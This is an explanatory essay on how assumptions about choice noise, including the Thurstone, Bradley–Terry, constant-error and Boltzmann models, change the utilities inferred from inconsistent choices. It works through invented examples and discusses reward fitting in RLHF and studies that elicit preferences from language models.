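# How assumptions about error shape the utilities inferred from inconsistent choices

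## Utilities, noise and the models that link them to choices

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often estimate what people want from what they choose. The estimate is usually a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers more. Because people choose inconsistently, anyone who fits a utility function to their choices must also make an assumption about error, meaning which choices are mistakes and how mistakes come about. This assumption is usually built into a standard formula and gets little attention, but it affects the estimated utilities.

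Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee on ten afternoons, and picks tea seven times and coffee three. No ranking of the two drinks predicts this record. If she strictly preferred one, she should have picked it all ten times. A tie would allow any split, so it gives no reason to expect seven and three rather than one and nine. Such inconsistency is common. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments going back to 1969 in which people chose differently when they met the same options repeatedly.

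The usual remedy is a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Someone whose fixed utility is higher for tea than for coffee can still choose coffee on an afternoon when coffee's random part is large. The model predicts a choice probability, which is how often a person picks one option over another when the same choice is repeated, or the share of a group that picks it.

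The probability of choosing one of two options depends on the gap between their utilities and on the link function, the curve that turns this gap into a choice probability. There is good evidence that the curve slopes upward. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a long line of perception experiments in which people pick the brighter or louder stimulus more reliably when the difference is larger, and a 1951 study by Mosteller and Nogee that found the same pattern with gambles. The exact shape of the curve is much harder to establish, so modelers have to make assumptions about it.

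### Four noise models

A noise model is an assumption about how a person's choices randomly depart from the option with the highest utility. Most of the literature uses one of four noise models. In the formulas below, d is the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee, and P(tea) is the probability that the person picks tea.

The Thurstone model dates from 1927. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares, say, two specimens of handwriting. The observer's impression of each specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the observer prefers whichever makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions of tea and coffee vary independently, each with a normal distribution, and their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, then

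P(tea) = Φ(d / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In the simplest version, Thurstone's Case V, the two standard deviations are equal. Thurstone did not claim to have discovered that the noise is normal. For a single observer he spaced out the scale so that the noise would come out normal, and he described the scale as "at best an artificial construct". He did think that experiments could test the choice, because positions worked out from one specimen's fluctuations ought to agree with those worked out from another's, and he expected only one form of distribution to pass. He admitted that he had no proof that the normal distribution was the one.

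The Bradley–Terry model takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who proposed it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess players in 1929. Each option has a positive worth, and the chance of picking tea is tea's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. A worth of 7 for tea and 3 for coffee gives 70 percent. If utility is the logarithm of worth, the formula becomes

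P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

which is the logistic curve.

In the constant-error model, every choice goes wrong with the same probability ε, which is less than one half:

P(tea) = 1 − ε if d is above zero, and ε if d is below zero

In the constant-error model, the probability of a mistake doesn't depend on how much the options differ in utility. A person is as likely to choose a penny over a fortune by mistake as to choose the brand of tea they like slightly less. This seems implausible, but the model fits some people's data better than competing models do. *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Harless and Camerer, 1994) used it to compare theories of how people choose between gambles.

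Boltzmann rationality is the common choice in AI research, where the options are often actions and the utility is a reward. It covers any number of options. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility times β, the rationality parameter:

P(a) = e^(β·u(a)) / (the sum of e^(β·u(b)) over all options b)

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option ever more reliably. For two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top leaves

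P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·d))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap multiplied by β. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses the same form, with a separate β for each agent.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula by maximum entropy. If a modeler knows only that a person's choices reach a certain average reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the most spread out of the distributions that fit, so it adds the least further information. This is a reasonable argument for using the formula when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people actually err this way. The formula also follows from some random utility models. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes that it results when the random part of utility has a Gumbel distribution, a bell shape with a longer tail on the right. Random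 utility models, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, are therefore a real alternative only when the noise has a different distribution.

Under this formula, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing tea and coffee stays the same whatever else is on the menu. Suppose a café that serves coffee in a white cup starts offering the same coffee in a blue cup too. If tea has a worth of 7 and each coffee a worth of 3, the probability of choosing tea falls from 70 percent to 54, though nobody's taste has changed. A real customer would presumably still pick tea seven times in ten and split the rest between the two cups. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* recommends the nested logit model for such cases because it groups similar options together.

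### One frequency, several gaps

The utility gap inferred from a 70 percent choice rate depends on the error model. The logistic curve gives a gap of 0.85, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. The normal curve gives 0.52 in units of the standard deviation of the difference. Thurstone used the standard deviation of a single option as his unit, which multiplies the gap by the square root of two, to 0.74. Under the constant-error model, ε is 0.3 and the gap can be any positive number.

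Each figure is in units of its own noise, so the logistic curve's larger figure doesn't mean that tea is better by a wider margin. The noise behind the logistic curve has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a gap of 0.85 is 0.47 standard deviations, not far from 0.52. Webb and Picinali (2025) had to deal with this difference in units when they simulated listening tests in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*. They had made up the true quality scores themselves, but they still had to rescale the fitted Bradley–Terry scores before they could measure their error.

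The two curves give different ratios between utility gaps, and these ratios do not depend on the unit. Say the same person picks tea over plain hot water 99 percent of the time. The gap between tea and water is then 5.4 times the gap between tea and coffee on the logistic curve, and 4.4 times on the normal curve. (No single ε can produce both 70 and 99 percent.) This does not change the ranking of the drinks, but it matters for choices that involve risk. If the fitted utilities also apply to gambles, swapping a sure coffee for a gamble between tea and hot water is worthwhile when the chance of tea is above 82 percent on the logistic curve, or above 77 percent on the normal one. The person has made no choices about gambles, and the difference between these thresholds comes entirely from the tails of the assumed noise.

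### What fitting can and cannot pin down

With more than two options, modelers usually fit the utilities by maximum likelihood, which means finding the set of utilities that makes the observed choices most probable under the model.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 by 112 to 28. The fitted model predicts about 116 to 24, because the results against the other two versions also affect the estimates. A single pair cannot test a link function, because some utility gap will always reproduce the observed frequency. The taste test has five compared pairs and only three free numbers, so it allows some check of the model. A standard test of fit gives no reason to doubt Bradley–Terry, but little reason to prefer it to Thurstone. Bradley says the two models give very similar results in applications.

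Constant error is easier to tell apart from the other noise models, and whether it fits best seems to vary from person to person. In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) used data from 80 people who had each answered 100 questions about gambles on two occasions. They combined nine theories of preference with two noise models, constant error and normal noise, and ranked the 18 combinations for each person. For two of the four people whose rankings they print, all nine constant-error versions ranked above all nine versions with normal noise. For another, normal noise took eight of the first nine places. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for one best error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. They also stress that they could not test the noise by itself, because knowing a person's true errors would require knowing her true preferences, so they had to fit both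 at once. More recent work sometimes mixes noise models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a Boltzmann rule with a fixed probability of a lapse, in which the choice doesn't depend on the values at all.

A quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine its value, given the assumptions. The probability of choosing tea is identified, because ten answers leave it uncertain but ten million would settle it. The level of the utilities is not identified, since adding 100 to both tea and coffee changes no choice. β is not identified either, because a choice frequency of 70 percent fixes only the product of β and the utility gap d, at 0.85. That could mean a β of 1 and a gap of 0.85, or a β of 0.1 and a gap of 8.5, and more data of the same kind will never separate them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from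 Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration reward, a case where the modeler already knows how much the options are worth.

If one β applies to every person and question, its value only sets the unit of utility, but if β varies, the values chosen are a substantive assumption. If a careful judge with a β of 2 and a careless one with a β of 1 both pick tea 70 percent of the time, tea's lead in utility is twice as large for the careless judge. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that standard methods hold β fixed and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each answer, which requires deciding which answers are reliable.

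A model is misspecified if its assumptions do not hold for the process that produced the data. Fitting such a model still produces estimates, with no warning that the assumptions are wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when a Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, fitting it yields the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted frequencies are closest to the true ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The fitted utilities can therefore depend on which comparisons the dataset contains.

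### Slips, changing tastes and different people

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list three interpretations of the noise. The same formula covers all three, so it does not specify what the noise is.

The person may always like tea better but choose coffee by mistake on three afternoons, because she misjudges or doesn't pay attention. Or her taste may change from day to day, in which case the three coffees were what she wanted and there was no error. Both explanations give 70 percent tea and a logistic gap of 0.85. A friend who wanted to please her would bring tea every day if the coffees were mistakes, but would ask first if her taste changes.

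The order of the answers could help here, since seven teas followed by three coffees look more like a change of taste than scattered mistakes. But modelers usually treat the answers as independent, so their order doesn't affect the calculation. A similar problem arises when someone is still learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning, and separately assumes that the person's estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

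The record may also come from ten people who answered once each. If seven prefer tea and three prefer coffee, the answers differ without anyone being inconsistent. Thurstone recognized that moving from one observer to a group requires an extra assumption, which he thought safe enough if the group "is not split in some curious way".

People whose choices are pooled sometimes have different preferences. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times. One judge picked the first diet once in ten comparisons, and the other picked it seven times in ten. In the pooled data the first diet wins 8 comparisons out of 20, the second 12 and the third 10, and a test finds no clear difference between the diets. When each judge's choices are fitted separately, the first diet is the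 worst of the three for one judge and the best for the other. The pooled utilities suggest someone nearly indifferent between the diets, which describes neither judge.

These distinctions matter more when the estimate guides action, as it does in a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from what they do or say. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward to the comparisons and train the model to score well on it. According to the 2023 survey, developers commonly fit the reward using the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1. A system trained this way inherits that model's assumptions about what counts as error.

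Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recall the well-known result that a modeler can infer nothing about preferences from choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise, and can "learn" anything with suitable ones. They mention a dataset on risky choices in which non-standard theories of preference do better if the noise is assumed to have the same spread in every question, but the standard theory does as well as any if the spread may vary. A fitted utility therefore depends on both the choices and the assumption about error. For the tea drinker, the choices supply a frequency of 0.7. The size of the utility gap comes from the assumed curve, and even the claim that she likes tea better needs some assumption about how she errs.

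## Three options chosen in a circle under different error models

For the tea drinker, the assumed curve changed the size of a utility gap but not the ranking. With three options, the error assumption can also change the ranking, as can the number of times the modeler asks each question. Two invented data sets show how.

### One ranking, many sets of gaps

In the first data set, a person chooses A over B 99 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. Nobody has asked her about A and C. Suppose the link function slopes upward and is symmetric, so that equal utilities give 50 percent and swapping the two options swaps the percentages. Every such curve ranks A first, B second and C third. (Noise that differs between pairs can upset this, a complication that comes up with the lottery in the next section.)

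The gaps follow from the frequencies in the same way as for tea and coffee. The logistic curve gives gaps of 4.60 for A–B and 0.41 for B–C, a ratio of 11.3. The normal curve gives gaps of 2.33 and 0.25, a ratio of 9.2. Other distributions give very different answers. In the table below, "noise" means the random part of the difference between two options.

| Noise | Gap A–B divided by gap B–C | Predicted choices of A over C | Chance of A that makes the gamble worth taking |
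|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.9 | 100% | 16.9% |
| Normal | 9.2 | 99.5% | 9.8% |
| Logistic | 11.3 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| Double exponential | 17.5 | 99.2% | 5.4% |
| Cauchy | 98 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The ratio grows as the tails of the error distribution get thicker. Cauchy noise occasionally produces enormous errors, so even a large utility gap leaves a fair chance of choosing the worse option, and only a far larger gap can explain a 99 percent choice rate. Uniform noise never exceeds a fixed limit, so a moderate gap is enough.

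The last column matters to anyone who acts on these utilities. Suppose an assistant can get the person either B for sure or a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise. If the fitted utilities apply to gambles, the gamble is better when the chance of A exceeds the gap B–C divided by the gap A–C. At a 9 percent chance of A, an assistant that fitted a logistic curve would take the gamble and one that fitted a normal curve would choose B, even though both curves fit the same data perfectly.

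The obvious remedy is to have the person choose between A and C directly. A single choice of C would rule out uniform noise. Telling logistic from normal noise is much harder, because the person would pick A 99.3 percent of the time under logistic noise and 99.5 percent under normal noise. In 7,500 choices, the person would pick C about 50 times under the first model and about 37 times under the second. That difference is roughly two standard errors, so a modeler could still easily choose the wrong model. Keeping that risk to 5 percent, whichever model is true, takes about 20,000 choices.

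Asking about a gamble takes fewer choices. The person chooses between B for sure and a coin toss between A and C. The logistic utilities predict that she takes the coin toss 89 percent of the time, and the normal ones 85 percent, so about 280 choices put the two predictions two standard errors apart. But the modeler must also assume that she weighs outcomes by their probabilities and that she is exactly as noisy about gambles as about plain options. If she takes the coin toss 87 percent of the time, the modeler won't know which assumption is wrong.

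### A circle of choices

In the second data set, the person answers 100 questions about each pair. She picks A over B 90 times, B over C 60 times and C over A 55 times. No ranking agrees with all three majorities. Any model that gives each option one fixed utility and uses a symmetric link must attribute at least one majority to error, and which one depends on the noise model.

The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a utility of 0.91, C 0.35 and B 0. The ranking A, C, B contradicts two of the three majorities, including the 60 choices of B over C, but it matches the order of total wins. A was chosen 90 times over B and 45 times over C, for a total of 135. C has 40 + 55 = 95 and B has 10 + 60 = 70. Butler (1997) notes in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* that when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the ranking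 by total wins. B ranks last because it lost heavily to A, and C ranks above B because it did well against A, the option that otherwise looks strongest.

Given the number of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model uses only each option's total wins. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, show why. If one choice of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A are all reversed, each option loses one win and gains one, so the totals and the fit stay the same. Reversing 19 such sets of three choices gives a record with no circle, in which the person picks A over B 71 times, C over B 59 times and A over C 64 times. Bradley–Terry assigns the same utilities to this record as to the original. Hamilton and colleagues also give the converse, due to Bühlmann and Huber in 1963, that among models that assign each option a strength and treat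 the comparisons as independent, only Bradley–Terry relies on the win totals alone.

The constant-error model gives every mistake the same probability, so the best ranking is the one that requires the fewest mistakes. The order A, B, C contradicts 10 choices of B over A, 40 of C over B and 55 of C over A, or 105 out of 300. The order C, A, B contradicts 115, the Bradley–Terry order A, C, B contradicts 125, and the other three orders contradict at least 175. The constant-error model therefore ranks the options A, B, C, with an error rate of 105/300, or 35 percent.

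An assistant who can supply only B or C will therefore supply C under Bradley–Terry and B under constant error. The person picks B over C 60 times in 100, which is direct evidence for B. But if her choices are noisy, her answers about A are also evidence about B and C, and they favor C. The noise model determines how much this indirect evidence counts against the direct evidence.

The data do little to settle which of the two error models is better. The Bradley–Terry fit makes the whole record 2.7 times as probable as the constant-error fit does, but it also has one more adjustable parameter, which is about enough to explain the advantage. Both models fit badly, each with a chi-square of about 46, when a value above 6 would already count against either. The test shows that something is wrong but doesn't indicate what the person wants.

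The circle might also involve no error. Someone choosing between flats may compare A with B on rent, B with C on commute, and C with A on street noise. She could then choose in a circle without making a mistake. *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* (2024) treats cycles as part of the structure of the preferences, and determines whether they are present by choosing between statistical models.

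In a simple version of the idea, the log odds of each choice equal the utility gap plus a fixed bonus of 0.93 for whichever option comes next in the circle. With utilities of 1.26 for A, 0.53 for C and 0 for B, this reproduces all three frequencies in the invented data exactly. However, the model has three free numbers, so it would have matched any three frequencies, and a modeler needs more than three options to test it. An assistant who accepts the circle as a preference also still has to choose when all three options are available, and the pairwise choices do not determine that choice.

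### How often each pair is compared

So far every pair in the circle has had 100 comparisons. Suppose the modeler instead asks about B and C 1,000 times, and the person picks B 600 times and C 400. All three percentages are unchanged, but the Bradley–Terry utilities are now 0.88 for A, 0.30 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above C instead of below it.

The ranking no longer follows total wins. A ranks first with only 135 wins, against 610 for B and 455 for C. When the numbers of comparisons are unequal, the model has to account for which options each one was compared against. The fitted model's expected number of wins for each option still equals the observed number.

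The table shows how the fits compare with the data, in choices per hundred.

| Choice | Observed | Bradley–Terry, equal numbers | Bradley–Terry, B–C asked ten times as often | Constant error, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90 | 71 | 64 | 65 |
| B over C | 60 | 41 | 57 | 65 |
| C over A | 55 | 36 | 29 | 35 |

With equal numbers of choices for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit is off by 19 percentage points on every pair. When B–C has ten times the weight, the fit moves close to the observed 60 percent for that pair but fits the other two pairs less well.

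The result by Pukdee and colleagues, that a misspecified Bradley–Terry fit lands on the nearest model with the pairs weighted by their frequency in the data, explains the switch. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a pair with true frequency p and fitted frequency q, it is

D = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Fitting minimizes the sum of D over all pairs, weighted by each pair's share of the comparisons. In the circle, going from equal numbers of questions to ten times as many about B–C lowers D for that pair from 0.070 to 0.001, but raises it from 0.104 to 0.176 for A–B and from 0.072 to 0.144 for C–A. Under the new weights, the drop for B–C outweighs the two increases.

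The two fits would still disagree about B and C if the modeler multiplied every count by a million, because only the proportions among the counts affect the ranking. When the other two pairs are compared 100 times each, B and C tie if they are compared with each other exactly 225 times, and B leads if they are compared more often. So the ranking depends on both the person's tastes and how often the questionnaire compares each pair, which the modeler may have decided for reasons of cost.

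The ranking under constant error also depends on how often the modeler asks about each pair. Asking more often about B and C does not change the ranking, but if the modeler asks about C and A more than 200 times and about each of the other pairs 100 times, the order that contradicts the fewest choices becomes C, A, B.

When the model is right, the proportions affect only precision. According to Pukdee and colleagues, Bradley–Terry can represent the preferences exactly if and only if each option has a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data, the odds of choosing one option over the other equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds for A over C must then equal the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C. In the circle, the odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, so they should be 13.5 to 1 for A over C. The observed odds are 45 to 55, or 0.82 to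 1.

They also describe a way of generating data that guarantees the condition, which is to draw the winning answer to each question from one distribution and the losing answer independently from another. A Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, and the utility of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Conversely, any preferences that a Bradley–Terry model represents could have come from some process of this kind. People who build datasets can therefore check whether the winning and losing answers are independent. If the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one, for instance, the two are strongly dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be misspecified.

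They tested the projection result on synthetic data. They started from known utilities, then distorted the choice frequencies so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them but the nearest one stayed the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted utilities approached the same target whether or not the frequencies had been distorted. But the predicted frequencies were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the distorted data, compared with 2.8 with the undistorted data. More comparisons brought the fit closer to the nearest Bradley–Terry model, but that model still could not match the distorted frequencies.

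### When the curve hardly matters

Many statisticians would find the first data set contrived, with some justification. Hamilton and colleagues, like Bradley, write that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone fits are usually very similar in practice. They cite, among others, Stern's 1992 paper *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?*, whose title question covers all models in which the choice probability depends on a difference in utility.

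The two fits are similar because the normal curve, stretched by a factor of about 1.7, stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve. The circle is a good test because its frequencies aren't extreme. A Thurstone fit with equal variances gives utilities of 0.58 for A, 0.22 for C and 0 for B, in standard deviations of the difference. In both this fit and the Bradley–Terry fit, A's lead over B is 2.6 times C's lead over B. Swapping one curve for the other therefore makes no noticeable difference except to the unit.

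The two models belong to a single family. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes models by Stern in which each option is assigned a random number from a gamma distribution and the larger number wins. Changing the shape of the distribution leads from Bradley–Terry to Thurstone, with other models in between. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 psychological argument by Thompson and Singh, which assumes that a sensation results from many small independent stimuli. Thurstone's model follows if the sensation is the average of these stimuli, which is approximately normal, and Bradley–Terry follows if it is the strongest of them. Both accounts are plausible, and it would take many choices to tell which is true of a given person.

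Sampling error is another reason not to worry about the curve. If the 60 percent in the first data set came from 100 choices, its standard error is about five percentage points. The logistic threshold for the gamble would be 4 percent at 55 percent and 12 percent at 65 percent. The difference between 8.1 and 9.8 looks small compared with that range. A modeler with 100 answers should collect more before worrying about the tails of the noise.

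These are good arguments for ignoring the choice of curve in most taste tests and chess leagues, where the purpose is to rank the options or predict the next result. They are weaker when the size of the utilities matters. The two curves nearly agree on frequencies, but the modeler has to infer utilities from those frequencies, and near 100 percent a small difference in frequency corresponds to a large difference in utility. On the logistic curve, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.04 units of utility around 60 percent and about 1.1 units around 99 percent. Collecting more data shrinks the sampling error but not the disagreement between the curves, so the choice of curve matters relatively more in large datasets.

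Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, try to recover an expert's beliefs, in the form of a probability density, by asking her which of two possibilities is more likely. They take her utility for a possibility to be the logarithm of its density, so even the unit of utility matters. If the modeler assumes noise twice as large as the real noise, all the inferred utility gaps double. This squares the density (apart from rescaling) and makes the expert look far more certain than she is. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that exact recovery requires both the right family of noise and the right noise level. They treat both as known, and offer separate checks in support of the method's robustness to that choice.

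The logistic and normal curves are nearly equivalent, but constant error ranked the three options in the circle differently, and thick-tailed noise such as Cauchy might too. With enough data, a modeler can try to learn the link function instead of assuming one, as discussed later for the ratings of chatbot answers.

### Thurstone utilities for language models

AI researchers now fit these models to choices made by AI systems as well as by people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and usually repeating each question ten times. They then fitted a Thurstone model to the answers. They report that larger models produce fewer circles, with the largest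 producing them in less than 1 percent of sampled triples. They also report that the fitted utilities predict choices more accurately in larger models. They conclude that these systems have coherent values, some objectionable.

The accuracy figures mostly test the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues converted each choice frequency to a single winner before computing accuracy, so predictions of 55 percent and 99 percent count as equally correct if the predicted favorite wins. All five noise distributions in the first table would score equally well on that data set. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the test on seven newer models and found an average accuracy of 94.4 percent on choices held back from the fit. This is strong evidence that the models rank the outcomes used consistently, but weak evidence about the size of the utility gaps between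 them.

Asking about gambles is a better test of the gaps between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and the two came closer together as the models got larger. This gives some support to the spacing of the utilities. Repeating the test with logistic utilities would show whether the normal curve contributes to this agreement.

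Their method of choosing questions also affects how much the error assumption matters. After an initial random batch, they picked new pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. The fit then depends less on the tails, because it builds large gaps out of many small ones, where the normal and logistic curves nearly agree. But the comparisons are also spread unevenly over the pairs. The argument about weights holds for any model fitted by maximum likelihood, so wherever the Thurstone model is wrong, the selection of pairs influences the utilities.

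Mazeika and colleagues' version of the Thurstone model gives each outcome its own mean and variance. A frequency near 50 percent can therefore mean either that the two outcomes have similar mean utilities or that the utility of at least one fluctuates a great deal. With 500 outcomes, there are 998 free numbers and 124,750 possible pairs, so the data can in principle distinguish these explanations. With three options, there are only three frequencies, too few to determine the four free numbers.

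If A and B share a standard deviation and C has its own, the likelihood keeps rising as C's standard deviation grows. In the limit, the fit predicts 90 choices of A over B, 52.5 of B over C and 47.5 of C over A, which is much closer to the data than either fit with a single noise level. It attributes the circle to wide variation in C's appeal, which makes choices between C and either other option nearly coin tosses.

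The average utility of C then depends on how large the software lets C's standard deviation get. If the cap is 10 times the standard deviation of the others, C comes out between A and B. If the cap is 100 times, C comes out far below both, about three times as far from B as A is, even though the person picked C 95 times out of 200. An assistant who looked only at the average utilities would treat C as better than B in the first case and as dreadful in the second. An extreme case like this is less likely with hundreds of outcomes, because each one's variance has to fit many comparisons. Still, anyone who uses the means should also look at the variances.

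Answers that change with the order of presentation raise a similar problem. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, which turns such a pair of answers into a 50–50 split, and they interpret the split as indifference. GPT-4o's response to different sums supports this reading, since it took the money in both orders when offered $10,000 and the car in both orders when offered $1,000. Averaging over orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

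But a fixed bonus for the first position would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model adds a bonus to the utility of whichever option is listed first, then picks the option with the higher total. It picks the first-listed option in both orders when the utility gap is smaller than the bonus, and the better option when the gap is larger. GPT-4o could then have a definite preference between the car and $3,000 that the bonus hides. Averaging over orders would still improve the predictions, since it cancels most of the bias.

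The two readings give different utilities. Suppose the true gap between two options is half a standard deviation and the bonus for coming first is two standard deviations. Under a normal error model, the system picks the better option 99 percent of the time when it comes first and 7 percent when it comes second, for an average of 53 percent. A modeler who ignores the bonus would infer from that average a gap of 0.08 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the true one.

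Statisticians have long been able to account for order by adding a term to Bradley–Terry, as they do for home advantage in sports. Butler reviews these extensions, which let the modeler estimate the order effect and the utilities together. The handling of order matters for what Mazeika and colleagues call exchange rates, such as their finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. An exchange rate is a point of indifference, where every symmetric curve gives 50 percent, so the shape of the noise matters less here than order does. In the car example, averaging over the two orders makes any sum at which GPT-4o always picks the first option look like a fair price, while an order term would put the fair price at one sum between $1,000 and $10,000.

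## Skewed noise and response times in a lottery refused six times in ten

Most of the noise discussed so far has been symmetric, meaning that a random swing toward one option is as likely as an equally large swing toward the other. Under symmetric noise, whichever option a person picks more than half the time has the higher utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example with skewed noise in which, on their definition of preference, this rule fails.

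A person chooses repeatedly between 1 for sure and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20 and otherwise nothing. Both pay 1 on average. Her utility for an amount of money m is m^α, where the exponent α describes her attitude to risk. At α = 1 she is indifferent, below 1 she prefers the sure amount, and above 1 she prefers the lottery. Her α changes from one occasion to the next, and every value between 0.4 and 1.4 is equally likely. The lottery's lead in utility on a given occasion is

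(1/20)·20^α − 1 = 20^(α−1) − 1

The lead is positive only when α is above 1, so she takes the lottery 40 percent of the time and the sure amount 60 percent. A modeler who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that she prefers the sure amount. But the lottery's average lead over all values of α is

(20^0.4 − 20^(−0.6)) / ln 20 − 1 ≈ 0.05

The lottery has the higher utility on average, even though she takes it less often, because its average lead when she takes it is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the sure amount when she takes that. Her α is spread evenly, but 20^(α−1) rises more and more steeply with α, so the lottery's lead can reach 2.31 while the sure amount's never exceeds 0.83.

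### How to average changing tastes

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define her preference by the average utility. The other reasonable summaries of the same tastes listed below all favor the sure amount. The first row is the paper's figure, and the rest are additional calculations.

| Summary of her tastes | Lottery minus sure amount | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, with the utility of 1 fixed at 1 | 0.05 | Lottery |
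| Average utility, with the utility of 20 fixed at 1 | −0.046 | Sure amount |
| Utility at the average α of 0.9 | −0.26 | Sure amount |
| Average cash value of the lottery, minus 1 | −0.12 | Sure amount |

The first two rows differ only in scale, the unit of utility, which the modeler is free to pick. The first uses m^α, which gives 1 a utility of 1 whatever α is. The second divides this by 20^α, which gives 20 a utility of 1. On each occasion she makes the same choice under both scales, but the average changes sign because the first scale gives more weight to the occasions when she likes risk and the second to those when she is cautious.

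We cannot tell from her choices which scale is right, so the modeler who assumed symmetric noise made a mistake only if the mean on the first scale is what matters. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues focus on the mean because in their models it equals the difference between the two utilities, and they see no obvious reason to care about other statistics. But the sign of the median doesn't depend on the scale, which is a reason to care about it. An assistant that has to buy one of the two options for her without knowing her mood also has to choose between the mean and the median. The sure amount matches what she would have picked on 60 percent of occasions, while the lottery gives her more utility on average if the first scale is right.

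### Why frequencies alone reveal no preference

Proposition 1 in *Time Will Tell* states precisely the well-known result mentioned in the first section. If the noise can have any shape, and a different one for each pair of options, choice frequencies reveal no preference. Here, data "reveal" a preference for x over y if x has at least as high a utility as y in every model that reproduces the data. The proof only needs to show that models with either ranking can reproduce any set of frequencies.

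The tea drinker, who picks tea seven times in ten, can illustrate the proof. Suppose that on 70 percent of afternoons tea leads by an amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. On the other 30 percent coffee leads by an amount between 0 and 9, again with all amounts equally likely. Tea's average lead is then

0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −1

This model predicts exactly the observed 70 percent, yet coffee has the higher utility by a full unit. Replacing the 9 with a larger number makes coffee's advantage as large as one likes, and widening tea's range instead gives tea an advantage of any size. The general proof uses the same two blocks. The probability in each block matches the choice frequency, and the modeler adjusts the widths to get any utility gap. (A later section covers a related theorem that also allows an arbitrary way of turning preferences into actions.)

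This applies even to a very lopsided record. In the previous section a person picked A over B 99 times in 100, and A ranked first under any symmetric curve. If the noise can be skewed, B could still have the higher utility, provided its average lead when she picks it is more than 99 times A's average lead when she picks A. The choice frequency shows only how often each option leads, but the average lead also depends on the size of the leads.

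Few people would take the two-block model seriously for tea and coffee. The lottery is more worrying because its skew comes from ordinary changes in attitude to risk.

### Noise in tastes and noise in utilities

In the lottery example the noise is in the person's taste, since α itself varies. Economists call this a random parameter model. The more common approach is to hold α fixed and add symmetric noise to the utilities. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, argue that the common approach can fail badly for choices involving risk or delay. We would expect a more risk-averse person to choose the safe option more often. Apesteguia and Ballester show that standard random utility models can violate this expectation, while random parameter models never do.

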